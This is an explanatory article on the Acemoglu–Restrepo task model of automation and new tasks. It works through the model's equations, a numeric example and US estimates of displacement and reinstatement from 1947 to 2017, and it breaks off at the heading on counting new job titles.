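# Does steering AI toward human-complementing tasks keep labour demand up? Displacement and reinstatement in the Acemoglu–Restrepo task model

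## Tasks, labour demand and the question about AI

The task model is an economic theory of how technology affects the demand for human work. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, developed its best-known version in a series of papers from 2016 onwards. In it, production consists of many tasks. Machines take over some of them from people, while new tasks appear for people to do. Some economists who use the model conclude that governments and companies should steer artificial intelligence (AI) toward tools that give people new things to do, and away from tools that only replace them. Whether this would keep up the demand for labour depends partly on how large these two effects are, and also on how closely AI resembles the machines that economists had in mind when they built the model.

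### A job as a list of tasks

Aircraft mechanics are a good example. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that the United States had 161,000 aircraft and avionics mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. *Aircraft Mechanics and Service Technicians*, a page in the US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, lists 38 tasks and scores each for importance. Certifying that finished work meets standards scores 87, keeping the repair logs 84, and removing or installing engines 79. Listening to a running engine for faults such as burned valves scores 70. Painting the aircraft scores lowest, at 49.

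Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for these workers. Their "Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to follow the work and tell an uncertified technician what to do next. The software finds the fault and chooses the repair, and a person does the manual work only until robots become dexterous enough. "Liftoff" trains aircraft mechanics to inspect and repair spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, and supports them once they start. The Automator therefore removes tasks from the mechanic's list, while Liftoff adds some. The "Assistant" does some of both. It suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then take on rarer and harder faults, but it also completes the paperwork, including the repair log, which is one of the more important tasks on the list. Since a tool can help workers overall and still automate one of their tasks, there is good reason to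 count tasks rather than tools.

Real cases are harder to classify than Liftoff. O*NET OnLine already lists modifying "space vehicles" among the core tasks of aircraft mechanics, so servicing a rocket could count as a new task or as an old one in a different setting. Any count of new tasks depends on how someone decides such cases.

### The terms

A task is a unit of work that goes into a product and that either labour or capital does. Capital here means machines and software, including AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting, marketing and transport. How finely to slice the work is up to the economist. A job usually bundles several tasks, and this can matter a great deal. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, point out that a taxi driver drives,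 makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car could cost the driver the whole job, although the driver could still do everything except the driving. (They then treat each job as a single task anyway, to keep their model simple.)

Automation is technology that lets capital do a task that labour used to do. The resulting loss of labour demand is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and producers want more labour for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. A new task is one that did not exist before and in which people have a comparative advantage when it appears. New tasks widen the range of human work, and the resulting gain in labour demand is the reinstatement effect.

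In this literature, labour demand usually means the wage bill, which is wages times employment. For the aircraft mechanics, it is roughly $12.7 billion a year, assuming median pay is close to the average. The measure is useful because pay and headcount can move in opposite directions. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the Automator to lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hire more of them. If airlines hired 10% more mechanics at 20% lower pay, employment would rise but the wage bill would fall by 12%. The wage bill does not show how a change divides between jobs and pay, or which workers gain and which lose.

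The labour share is the fraction of the value produced that goes to workers. If a repair shop adds $10 million of value a year, after paying for parts, and pays its staff $6 million, its labour share is 60%. After the shop buys diagnostic software, its value added rises to $15 million and its wage bill to $7.5 million. The wage bill has grown by a quarter, but the labour share has fallen to 50%. People sometimes disagree about whether automation hurts workers because some are looking at the wage bill and others at the labour share.

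The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers replace one task or input with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of one, if the relative price of one rises by 10%, producers use about 10% less of it relative to the other, and the split of spending between them stays the same. Below one, producers cannot switch as easily, so the one that has become more expensive takes up more of the budget. An airline cannot make up for skipped inspections with extra oil changes, so the elasticity between those tasks is low. Within a single task that can be automated, however, the model treats a machine and a person as perfect substitutes, so producers use whichever is cheaper.

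A producer has a comparative advantage in the tasks it does best relative to the alternative producer. Suppose software writes a repair log in a hundredth of the time a mechanic needs and finds a fault in half the time. The software is better at both, but the mechanic has a comparative advantage in finding faults. If machine time is scarce, its owner will use it for the logs. Comparative advantage can therefore leave people with work even when machines are better at everything, but the work may not pay well, because the mechanic still has to be cheaper than the software for the same result.

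### Why economists turned to tasks

In the older textbook approach, output depends on the amounts of capital and labour, and technology makes one or the other more productive in everything it does. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, object that this approach can hardly describe a machine that harms workers, because more productive capital always raises wages and more productive labour lowers them only under unrealistic assumptions. It also describes automation poorly, since a welding robot does not make the welder better at welding. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, had already modelled inventions that reduce the labour needed for production and raise the capital needed, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. He and Nakamura later pointed out that the labour share in his model falls to zero in the long run, which has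 not happened in real economies. A steady supply of new tasks for labour is one way to prevent that result. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks a computer could do and concluded that it could do those that follow explicit rules. Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, built a model in which technology could change the match between workers' skills and tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, which became a journal article in 2018, then put automation and the creation of new tasks into one framework, and their 2019 work applied it to American data.

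### The argument for steering AI

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, call AI a "technology platform" that developers can take in many directions, whereas industrial robots have a fairly specific economic use, replacing people in narrow tasks. In one of their examples, software could track how each pupil learns a given subject and recommend ways to teach that pupil. Schools would then need more teachers, with more varied skills, to do the individual teaching. They call this "reinstating AI". The more recent name is pro-worker AI, which Simon Johnson, in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, describes as "deploying AI in a way that increases the demand for human expertise".

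Steering AI means using policy, funding or design to direct it toward tasks that complement people. Advocates of steering think the industry is heading the other way. In Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, Acemoglu says that AI researchers passed over the idea of machines that complement people and took up a "replacing humans agenda" instead.

In the weak version of the argument, steering AI leaves labour demand somewhat higher than it would otherwise have been, which could be true even if labour demand collapses. The stronger version, that steering keeps labour demand up, requires four premises to all be true.

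1. New tasks raise labour demand. In the model this is close to true by definition, because Acemoglu and Restrepo reserve the term for tasks that favour labour. They mention in a footnote that some new tasks favour capital, such as automated detection, and set those aside. History offers support: the railways and cranes of the Second Industrial Revolution replaced stagecoaches and dock workers, and the same period brought jobs for engineers, machinists, conductors and back-office staff. An AI product that creates new work for other software would not count.

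2. Steering yields more new tasks than would have appeared anyway. Tools of the right kind have to be technically possible, and policy has to be able to move developers and employers toward them. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that markets can get stuck, since researchers and companies tend to follow whichever approach is ahead, even if another would be more productive. But in *The Race Between Machine and Man* the same two economists also describe a force that needs no policy at all. A wave of automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks. Steering only gets credit for what it adds to that.

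3. People keep the new tasks long enough. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that machines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that humans have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, and horses did not. This is an assumption about people and machines, and it could stop being true. A recent case is uncomfortable for it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that automation now threatens many of them. They regard most of this as more of an old kind of work, because the skills were easy to acquire, so it is not a clean test. It does show how short the interval between creation and automation can be.

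4. The amount is large enough to matter against displacement. A convenient measure is the offset ratio, the reinstatement effect divided by the displacement effect over the same period. If automation takes 1% off labour demand in a year and new tasks add 0.6%, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio below one does not by itself mean that labour demand falls, because the productivity effect comes on top. It does mean that labour is losing ground in the division of tasks, and that the wage bill depends on productivity to make up the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo doubt that the jobs people most often mention here, training and monitoring the AI systems themselves, could be numerous enough.

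The argument depends mostly on the later premises, so accepting the first does not settle the matter. A programme could produce thousands of new tasks and still do little for workers if machines could do those tasks within a year.

### One system, many tasks

In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving a car through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of tasks that nobody could reduce to rules a computer could follow. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. General-purpose AI systems can perform many kinds of task without separate engineering for each. By late 2026, a single such system can read the cheque, translate a letter, write and test software, analyse a spreadsheet and draft a contract. These systems also work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision.

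General-purpose AI may not fit the way the model divides work between people and machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange tasks in a line. Machines can do the tasks up to a certain point, and people do the rest. New tasks are added at the far end, where people have the advantage. Automation moves the dividing point further along the line. This fits a welding robot, which takes over welding and no other task. But a general-purpose system can get better at hundreds of tasks in one release, so the point may move a long way at once. The system may also be able to do a new task as soon as it appears, in which case people would never be employed to do it.

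Acemoglu and colleagues see the same flexibility as a reason for hope. Older software was useful for automation because it followed rules reliably. AI does not, so they trust it less to act alone and value it more as an adviser. A tool must be nearly flawless to replace an expert, but it can help one even if it sometimes makes mistakes. This argument is sensible for unreliable systems, but it weakens as they become more reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this, writing that the core tasks of educators, health-care workers and craft workers are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present".

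## How automation and new tasks change labour demand in the model

Acemoglu and Restrepo give each task on the line a number, z, between N − 1 and N, with higher numbers for newer and more complex tasks. The line always has a length of one, so a stretch of 0.05 represents 5% of the tasks in production. People can do every task on the line, but machines can do only those numbered up to I. Automation is an increase in I, and the arrival of new tasks is an increase in N.

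Since the line's length is fixed, each new task at the top pushes an old one off the bottom. To illustrate why old tasks might drop out, Acemoglu and Restrepo note in their 2016 paper that early power looms do not fit into modern textile production, nor 19th-century bookkeeping methods into a computerised office. Machines already do the tasks at the bottom, so a new task for people lengthens the human part of the line and shortens the machine part by the same amount.

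### Who does which task

In tasks up to I, firms use whichever is cheaper per unit of finished work. Suppose a mechanic costs $40 an hour and a machine completes one unit of any automatable task for $20. Near the bottom of the line, the mechanic completes one unit an hour, so labour costs $40 per unit and the firm uses the machine. Further up, the mechanic completes four units an hour, at $10 each, and the firm keeps the mechanic. The costs are equal where the mechanic completes two units an hour. (The model measures each task in units that cost the machine the same, so "four units an hour" means that the mechanic is good at the task relative to the machine.)

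Automation can therefore be limited by either technology or cost. If machines can handle tasks only up to the point where a mechanic completes 1.5 units an hour, firms automate everything they can and would like to automate more. If machines can handle tasks up to the point where a mechanic completes three units an hour, firms still stop at two, because people are cheaper beyond that. In this second case, a further technical advance changes neither output nor wages until machines become cheaper or wages rise. Most of the model's results, including those below, are for the first case, in which technology limits automation.

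### Output and the labour share

Adding up all the tasks gives an equation for value added in a sector, which in the 2019 version of the model is:

Y = Π(I,N) × {Γ(I,N)^(1/σ) × (A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ(I,N))^(1/σ) × (A_K K)^((σ−1)/σ)}^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is value added, L is the amount of labour and K is the amount of capital.
- A_L and A_K are the general productivity of labour and of capital, which apply to every task that each of them does.
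- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As long as the division of tasks stays put, it is also the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole.
- Γ (capital gamma) is the task content of production, meaning the weight of the tasks that people do.
- Π (capital pi) is overall productivity, which rises when firms hand a task to whichever of the two does it more cheaply.

Apart from Γ and Π, this is a standard production function. The weights on labour and capital, which textbooks treat as constants, depend here on technology. If σ is 1, Γ is N − I, the length of the human part of the line. For other values of σ, Γ also depends on how productive people and machines are in the tasks they perform. Labour's productivity in task z is γ_L(z), and capital's is γ_K(z). Let G_L be the integral of γ_L(z)^(σ−1) from I to N, and G_K the integral of γ_K(z)^(σ−1) from N − 1 to I.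 Then Γ = G_L/(G_L + G_K), and Π = (G_L + G_K)^(1/(σ−1)). Automation lowers Γ and new tasks raise it, whatever the value of σ.

The labour share, s_L, follows from the same set-up. With W for the wage and R for the rental rate of capital, it is:

s_L = 1 / {1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((W/A_L)/(R/A_K))^(σ−1)}

This share depends on Γ and on the price of labour relative to capital, adjusted for the productivity of each. A higher effective wage raises the labour share if σ is below 1, lowers it if σ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if σ is exactly 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the substitution effect, and they use 0.8 as their main estimate of σ. In the textbook approach, only this effect changes the labour share.

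### Automation

The wage bill is value added multiplied by the labour share. In logarithms, the proportional changes in the two simply add up:

Effect of automation on labour demand = productivity effect + displacement effect

The productivity effect is the rise in value added, and the displacement effect is the fall in the labour share. For a small increase in I, with the amounts of capital and labour held fixed, they are:

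Productivity effect = (c_K^(1−σ) − c_L^(1−σ)) / (σ − 1)

Displacement effect = (1/σ) × ((1 − s_L)/(1 − Γ)) × (∂ln Γ/∂I)

Here c_L = W/(A_L γ_L(I)) is the cost of having a person do the task at the dividing point, and c_K = R/(A_K γ_K(I)) is the cost of having a machine do it. The productivity effect is positive whenever the machine is cheaper, and when σ = 1 it equals the log cost saving, ln(c_L/c_K). The last term in the displacement effect is the proportional change in Γ as the dividing point moves up. This term is always negative, so automation lowers the sector's labour share.

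Automation can raise or lower the wage, because the productivity effect raises it and displacement lowers it. Displacement works by what Acemoglu and Restrepo describe as "bunching workers into fewer tasks". The same number of people produce more of each remaining task, so each extra unit is worth less, which pushes wages down. The rental rate of capital, by contrast, always rises.

Automation can also reduce employment. In the 2016 version, households decide how much to work, and they work less when wages fall relative to income from capital. Automation raises output by more than it raises wages, so employment falls even when wages rise. New tasks raise employment. In the journal version, *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) write that automation with a fixed capital stock "reduces employment and the labor share, and may even reduce wages". The employment result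 depends on a particular assumption about how people value leisure, although Acemoglu and Restrepo expect a similar tendency more generally.

Newer models of AI use the same split. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the response of wages to AI is the rise in output per worker minus the fall in labour's share of income. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) also finds that automation unambiguously lowers the labour share, while its effect on wages has a positive and a negative part. This agreement shows how widely economists have adopted the framework, but it is weak evidence that the framework is right, because the result follows almost directly from the shared assumptions.

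### So-so automation

In this model, automating a given set of tasks hurts workers most when the machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. A machine that is 2% cheaper than a person displaces as many tasks as one that is 90% cheaper, but it adds much less to output, so there is little extra demand for the remaining human tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". Their main example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but is generally thought to be of low quality.

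The savings from automation depend on wages as well as on the machine. Replacing scarce, expensive labour saves a lot, which makes automation more likely to raise labour demand, but there is little to save where wages are low and workers already do the task well. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this might be why automation appears to have had more positive effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States, though these countries differ in many other ways.

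A better machine is better for workers than a worse one if it takes over the same tasks, so the number of automated tasks is not enough to predict what happens to pay. In practice, a more capable system may also take over more tasks, and then both effects grow. The argument therefore does not show that more capable AI is safer for workers than less capable AI.

Machines can also get better at tasks they already do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "deepening of automation", and it has a productivity effect but no displacement effect, because workers lose no tasks. If a repair shop's software already writes the logs, a faster version takes no more work away from the mechanics and makes repairs cheaper. A so-so technology can therefore become less harmful if its makers keep improving it without extending it to more tasks.

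### New tasks

New tasks have a productivity effect as well, and their effect on the labour share is positive:

Effect of new tasks on labour demand = productivity effect + reinstatement effect

The reinstatement effect has the same formula as the displacement effect, except that N changes instead of I. Γ rises, so the labour share rises at any value of σ. Output also rises, provided a person doing the new task costs less than a machine doing the old task it replaces. Because the labour share and output both rise, new tasks always raise labour demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo's examples from textiles include computerised design, new methods of market research and managerial work on targeting demand. Owners of capital may lose from new tasks, because the rental rate can fall when the productivity gain is small.

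The main results do not depend on old tasks disappearing. When the length of the line is fixed, every new task for people removes one from machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo also work out a version in which new tasks add to the old ones, so the line runs from 0 to N and gets longer. The task content still shifts toward labour. Output rises only if people can do the new tasks cheaply enough, which is now a condition on the effective wage alone.

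Automation and new tasks are two of the four kinds of technological change in *Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of recent work on the task model. The other two make labour or capital more productive in tasks they already do. These do not move tasks between people and machines, so in the equations they change A_L or A_K but not Γ.

### A worked example

The equations are easiest to follow when σ equals 1 and the amounts of capital and labour are fixed. The labour share is then N − I, so if people do 60% of the tasks and value added is 100, the wage bill is 60.

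Now firms automate 0.05 of the tasks, which lowers the labour share from 0.60 to 0.55. Before any gain in productivity, the wage bill falls by 8.7 log points (ln(0.55/0.60) = −0.087), or 8.3%. Since the amount of labour is fixed, the wage falls in the same proportion. Logs are convenient here because the separate effects can be added.

Suppose that machines do these tasks for 30% less than people did. In logs, a 30% saving is ln(1/0.70), or 0.357. The saving applies to 5% of production, so value added rises by 0.05 × 0.357, or about 1.8%. The net effect on the wage bill is −8.7% + 1.8%, or −6.9%. With a saving of only 5%, value added would rise by 0.3% and the wage bill would fall by 8.4%.

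Labour demand breaks even only if the productivity effect reaches 8.7%. This requires a log saving of 0.087/0.05, or 1.74, which means the cost of the automated tasks has to fall by about 82%. The saving has to be so large because it comes only from the automated tasks, while the displacement effect lowers labour's share of everything produced. The required saving also rises as the labour share falls. For a very small step of automation, the cost has to fall by 81% if the labour share is 0.60, and by 96% if it is 0.30.

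Finally, new tasks of measure 0.05 appear and replace an equal measure of machine tasks at the bottom of the line, which returns the labour share to 0.60. If the new tasks also cost 30% less than the tasks they replace, value added rises by another 1.8%.

| Stage | Labour share | Value added | Wage bill | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Automate 0.05, no cost saving | 0.55 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
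| Automate 0.05, 82% cost saving | 0.55 | 109.1 | 60.0 | 49.1 |
| Automate 0.05, 30% cost saving | 0.55 | 101.8 | 56.0 | 45.8 |
| Then add 0.05 of new tasks | 0.60 | 103.6 | 62.2 | 41.5 |

The offset ratio in the last row is 1 because reinstatement has exactly cancelled displacement. The wage bill ends up higher than at the start, and the whole increase comes from productivity. Capital income first rises by almost 15% and then falls most of the way back, so the owners of capital have less reason than workers to want the last step.

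Without new tasks, better machines could also restore the wage bill. If machines became about 17% more productive across the 0.45 share of tasks they now do, the wage bill would return to 60, although the labour share would stay at 0.55.

The 30% saving is an average over the newly automated tasks, each measured at the wages and rental rates that hold when firms automate it. Automation changes these prices by making labour cheaper relative to capital. If the saving is instead 30% at the original prices, and machines are equally good at all of these tasks, it falls to about 14% by the last task, and the productivity effect is about 1.3% rather than 1.8%.

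### When capital can grow

The fixed capital stock matters much more than these refinements. In the example, the same stock of machines is spread over more tasks, so the rental rate of capital rises. In a real economy, a higher return would attract investment. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the field, considers the opposite extreme, in which investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged cost. With competitive markets and constant returns to scale, average wages must then rise, because the price of capital does not change and the gains from cheaper production go to labour.

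With the same 30% saving at the original wage but a constant rental rate, automating 0.05 of the tasks raises the wage by about 3%, whereas the wage fell by about 7% in the example with fixed capital. Value added rises by about 13%, but this requires the capital stock to grow by about 27%. The labour share is still 0.55.

This qualifies the case for new tasks. Displacement lowers the labour share whether or not capital can grow, but in a competitive economy it lowers the average wage only if investment is slow or limited. The case with limited capital is best seen as the short run, and the case with growing capital as the long run. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's dynamic model, too, automation raises wages in the long run but still reduces the labour share. How long the short run lasts is an empirical question, but it could last many years for workers if automation keeps outpacing investment.

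Average wages can also hide large losses for some workers. Restrepo's version of the model has many groups of workers with different skills. When machines take over one group's tasks, its members compete with other groups for tasks, which spreads the losses across groups. If they can move easily, all wages change by about the same amount, and with elastic capital they all rise. A displaced group loses in absolute terms only if its members cannot move easily and the cost savings from automation are small, as they are with so-so automation.

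### More than one industry

In an economy with several industries, technology can also affect labour demand by shifting activity between them, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the composition effect. The economy's wage bill is GDP multiplied by the average labour share, with each industry weighted by its share of total value added. Labour demand therefore rises when automation in one industry shifts activity toward industries with a higher labour share, and falls when it shifts activity toward industries with a lower one.

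Acemoglu and Restrepo use 19th-century American farming as an example. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, and the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Changes in factor prices can hardly explain such a large fall, because with σ at 0.8, effective wages would have had to drop by about 99% relative to the cost of capital. If the figures are accurate, displacement is a much better explanation.

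Agriculture was about a third of the economy, so a fall of 16 percentage points in its labour share would alone have lowered the national labour share by about 5 points. Aggregate labour demand still rose. Activity moved from farms to industry, where the labour share was much higher, and industry's own labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. As a rough guide to the composition effect, moving 14% of the economy's value added from a sector with a labour share of 17% to one with 55% would raise the national share by about 5 points, enough to offset the fall in agriculture. Acemoglu and Restrepo read the rise within industry as a sign of reinstatement, pointing to new jobs in factories and later in offices.

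This case is encouraging, but labour demand held up partly because workers could move to a much more labour-intensive sector. The composition effect can also be negative, as it would be if AI automated work in a labour-intensive service and spending then moved to data centres. The effect has been small in the United States since 1987.

Reallocation also takes place between companies, and this makes evidence from individual firms easy to misread. A firm that automates can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals. In Restrepo's formula, the change in its employment relative to firms that do not automate is:

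(Demand elasticity − elasticity between tasks) × productivity gain − displacement effect

Suppose the firm's demand elasticity is 10, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the quantity it sells by about 10%. If it automates 0.05 of its tasks, as in the worked example, its employment gains (10 − 1) × 1.8% from higher sales and loses 8.7% to displacement, so it grows by about 7% compared with its rivals. If every firm did the same, none would take customers from the others, and with fixed capital the wage bill would fall by the 6.9% calculated above. Employment can therefore grow at companies that adopt AI while overall labour demand falls.

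### What the results depend on

At any elasticity of substitution, automation lowers the labour share of the sector that adopts it, and new tasks raise both the labour share and labour demand. Restrepo confirms the result on automation in the version with many groups of workers. In that version, cheaper machine tasks can partly offset the fall in the labour share when σ is below 1, but never reverse it. The economy-wide labour share is harder to predict, because automation also changes wages and moves activity between firms and industries. Restrepo expects these indirect effects to be small.

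The example's exact numbers hold only when σ is 1, because only then does the labour share equal N − I and changes in relative wages do not affect it. With σ at 0.8 and fixed capital and labour, the same fall in Γ from 0.60 to 0.55 would reduce a labour share of 0.60 to about 0.54, because the remaining human tasks are poorer substitutes for the others and their price falls further. The example is a good guide to the relative sizes of the effects, but its figures are not accurate to the second decimal place.

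The model also relies on several assumptions about production and markets.

- One factor does each task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a common simplification. Restrepo defends it for narrow tasks such as welding a car part, but notes two kinds of exception. Early spinning and weaving machines replaced skilled artisans and still needed women and children to tend them, and some customers prefer to deal with a person.

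- The tasks form a single order, so automation always takes the next task in line. Improving a machine at one task does not let it jump ahead to a much higher one.

- Markets are competitive. Firms pay the going wage and hire labour until another hour is worth no more than it costs. The accounting still works if unions bargain over wages, as long as firms then choose how many people to employ. It can fail if an employer has enough power to hold wages down, or if companies change their profit margins.

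- There is one kind of labour. In an extension of the 2016 model with different skills, both automation and new tasks at first increase inequality, since skilled workers have the advantage in new tasks. Over time, new tasks become more standardised and less skilled workers can do them too.

- Machines are cheaper than people in every task up to I, and people are cheaper in new tasks than machines are in the oldest ones. This requires the amount of capital per worker to lie within a certain range. With too little capital, machine time is so expensive that firms do not automate everything they could. With too much, machines are so cheap that replacing an old machine task with a new human one does not pay, and firms leave the new task unused.

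The last assumption concerns the costs of people and machines, so it can fail without any change in what people are able to do.

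## How large displacement and reinstatement have been in the United States

No statistical agency counts the tasks in an economy or records which ones pass from people to machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement and reinstatement from changes in the labour share. They estimate how much of the change in each industry's share comes from the price of labour relative to capital, and attribute the rest to automation and new tasks. Using this method on American industries from 1947 to 2017, they estimated in 2019 that new tasks offset nearly all of the displacement before 1987 and about half of it afterwards.

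### How the decomposition works

The calculation starts with the growth of the private-sector wage bill per head of population and divides it into four parts:

Growth of the wage bill = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the productivity effect as the growth of GDP per person. For the composition effect, they multiply the change in each industry's share of total value added by its labour share and add up the results. The substitution effect takes more work. From the formula for the labour share, it is roughly this for each industry:

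Substitution effect = (1 − σ) × (1 − s_L) × growth of (W/A_L)/(R/A_K)

Official statistics are enough to work out wages and the cost of capital, but not σ or the productivity terms. Acemoglu and Restrepo take σ = 0.8 from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. They also assume that labour's productivity grew 2% a year faster than capital's until 1987 and 1.46% a year faster after that, which were the growth rates of output per worker in those periods.

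Suppose that, after 1987, wages in some industry rise 3% a year faster than the cost of capital. Subtracting 1.46% leaves growth of 1.54% in the effective relative wage. With a labour share of 60%, the substitution effect is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1.54%, so prices alone should have raised the labour share by about 0.12% a year. If the share fell by 0.5% a year instead, the change in task content is −0.5% − 0.12%, or −0.62% a year.

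To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo average these residuals over five years in each industry. They count negative averages as displacement and positive averages as reinstatement, then add up each group, giving larger industries more weight. The data cover 43 industries for 1947–1987 and 61 for 1987–2017, and leave out the income of the self-employed.

### The estimates for 1947–2017

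| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Composition and substitution (remainder) | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Offset ratio | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Before 1987 there was plenty of automation, but new tasks almost exactly offset its effect on the task content of production, and the wage bill grew with productivity. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed. The net loss of 0.35% a year added up to about 10% of labour demand over the three decades. The wage bill per person still grew over the period as a whole, but hardly at all after 2000.

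Manufacturing changed the most. Before 1987, displacement and reinstatement there were both substantial and roughly offset each other. From 1987 to 2017, displacement in manufacturing ran at about 1.1% a year, or about 30% in total. The labour share also fell noticeably in construction and mining. Unlike the 19th-century move from farms to factories, the continuing move from manufacturing to services had little effect on labour demand, because the two sectors have similar labour shares.

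The table also shows that wage bill growth fell by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Slower productivity growth accounts for roughly three-quarters of that fall, and the change in task content accounts for most of the rest. The two may be connected, since new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation raises it very little, but the decomposition cannot show how much of the productivity slowdown came from the change in task content.

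Faster displacement accounts for about two-thirds of the deterioration in task content, and weaker reinstatement for one-third. If reinstatement had continued at its earlier rate of 0.47%, it would have offset only about two-thirds of displacement after 1987. The American record therefore gives some support to the case for more new tasks, but at least as much to the case for less automation, or for automation that saves more money.

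### Checks against robots and job titles

A residual can include the effects of anything the calculation omits, so Acemoglu and Restrepo compared theirs with more direct measures of technology for 1987–2017. They used three measures of automation: the spread of industrial robots, the share of routine jobs in an industry in 1990, and, for 148 detailed manufacturing industries, the share of firms using equipment such as computer-controlled machinery. By all three measures, task content moved further against labour in industries with more automation.

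Acemoglu and Restrepo measured new tasks in four ways. Two were an industry's 1990 shares of employment in occupations with many new job titles and in occupations where workers reported many "emerging tasks". The other two were the share of the industry's employment growth that came from occupations it did not have in 1990, and the increase in its number of occupations. Task content moved toward labour in industries that scored higher on these measures. The results held when they controlled for Chinese imports and offshoring.

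These checks are decent evidence that the residual identifies the right industries, but weaker evidence for the size of the two effects, because a measure can rank industries correctly and still be wrong about the total. They also compare industries with each other after 1987, whereas the most important claim is about a change between the earlier period and the later one. On that change, Acemoglu and Restrepo cite 2018 work by David Autor of MIT and the economist Anna Salomons, who found that technological improvements were associated with falling labour shares after 1980 but not in earlier decades.

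Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether the changes in industries' labour shares could be explained without changes in task content. They calculated how much more productive labour or capital would have had to become in the tasks each already did. The required gains were several times larger than all measured productivity growth over seven decades. Their results also hold under reasonable changes to σ and to the assumed growth rates. The assumed rates of 2% and 1.46% are probably too high, since some of the growth in output per worker came from other sources, and lower rates would make displacement larger. With a rate of zero, the residual in the example above would be −0.74% rather than −0.62%.

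### What the residual could be hiding

The split between displacement and reinstatement is less certain than their net effect. If an industry automates some tasks and adds new ones within the same five years, the estimates capture only the difference between the two effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo justify this approach with their theory of innovation, in which an industry pursues one kind of technology or the other depending on wages and the cost of capital. They acknowledge that if industries do both at once, their estimates of both effects are too low.

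Displacement and reinstatement that cancel out in the data can greatly affect the offset ratio. Suppose that after 1987 an extra 0.3% a year of each went unmeasured because they cancelled out. The true figures would be 1.0% and 0.65%, so the ratio would be 0.65 instead of 0.50, but the net loss would still be 0.35% a year. Errors in the measured labour shares have the opposite effect on the ratio. They create false displacement in some industries and false reinstatement in others, which pushes the measured ratio toward one. This is the reason for the five-year averages. The net change is therefore more reliable than the ratio.

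A more basic problem is that the method can mistake higher mark-ups for displacement. Take a repair shop with value added of $10 million and a wage bill of $6 million. If it faces less competition and raises its prices, value added might rise to $10.5 million for the same work. The labour share falls from 60% to about 57%, and the method counts this as displacement of nearly 5%, although no machine has taken over any work. An employer that gains the power to hold wages down can produce a similar error. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge both problems and leave them to later work. The link with robots and routine jobs is a partial answer, since a general rise in profit margins would not produce it, but such a rise could still inflate the estimate of total displacement.

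Offshoring does take tasks away from American workers. The residual is more negative in industries that moved more of their intermediate production abroad, so some of what the table calls displacement is work that went to people in other countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that offshoring affected different industries from automation, and that controlling for it leaves the link with automation unchanged. This supports their finding that automation mattered, but the 0.70% still includes offshoring. Imports of finished goods are less of a problem for the estimate because they affect sales and the mix of industries rather than how an industry divides its own tasks, and the residual is unrelated to them.

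Acemoglu and Restrepo have since made a second set of estimates, which Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* summarises. Displacement was 17% and reinstatement 19% in 1947–1987, against 16% and 10% in 1987–2016, so the offset ratio fell from about 1.1 to 0.6. Averaged over each period, reinstatement was about 0.48% a year and then 0.34%, almost the same as in the 2019 estimates. Displacement was lower than in those estimates, at about 0.43% a year and then 0.55%. The two sets are not independent, because the same economists produced both, but comparing them gives some idea of the margin of error. An offset ratio of between 0.5 and 0.65 since 1987 seems reasonable, though it is less certain than the decimals imply.

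Both sets of estimates end before generative AI. They describe the effects of robots, office software and offshoring, and the ratio of displacement to reinstatement may differ for AI.

### Counting new job titles

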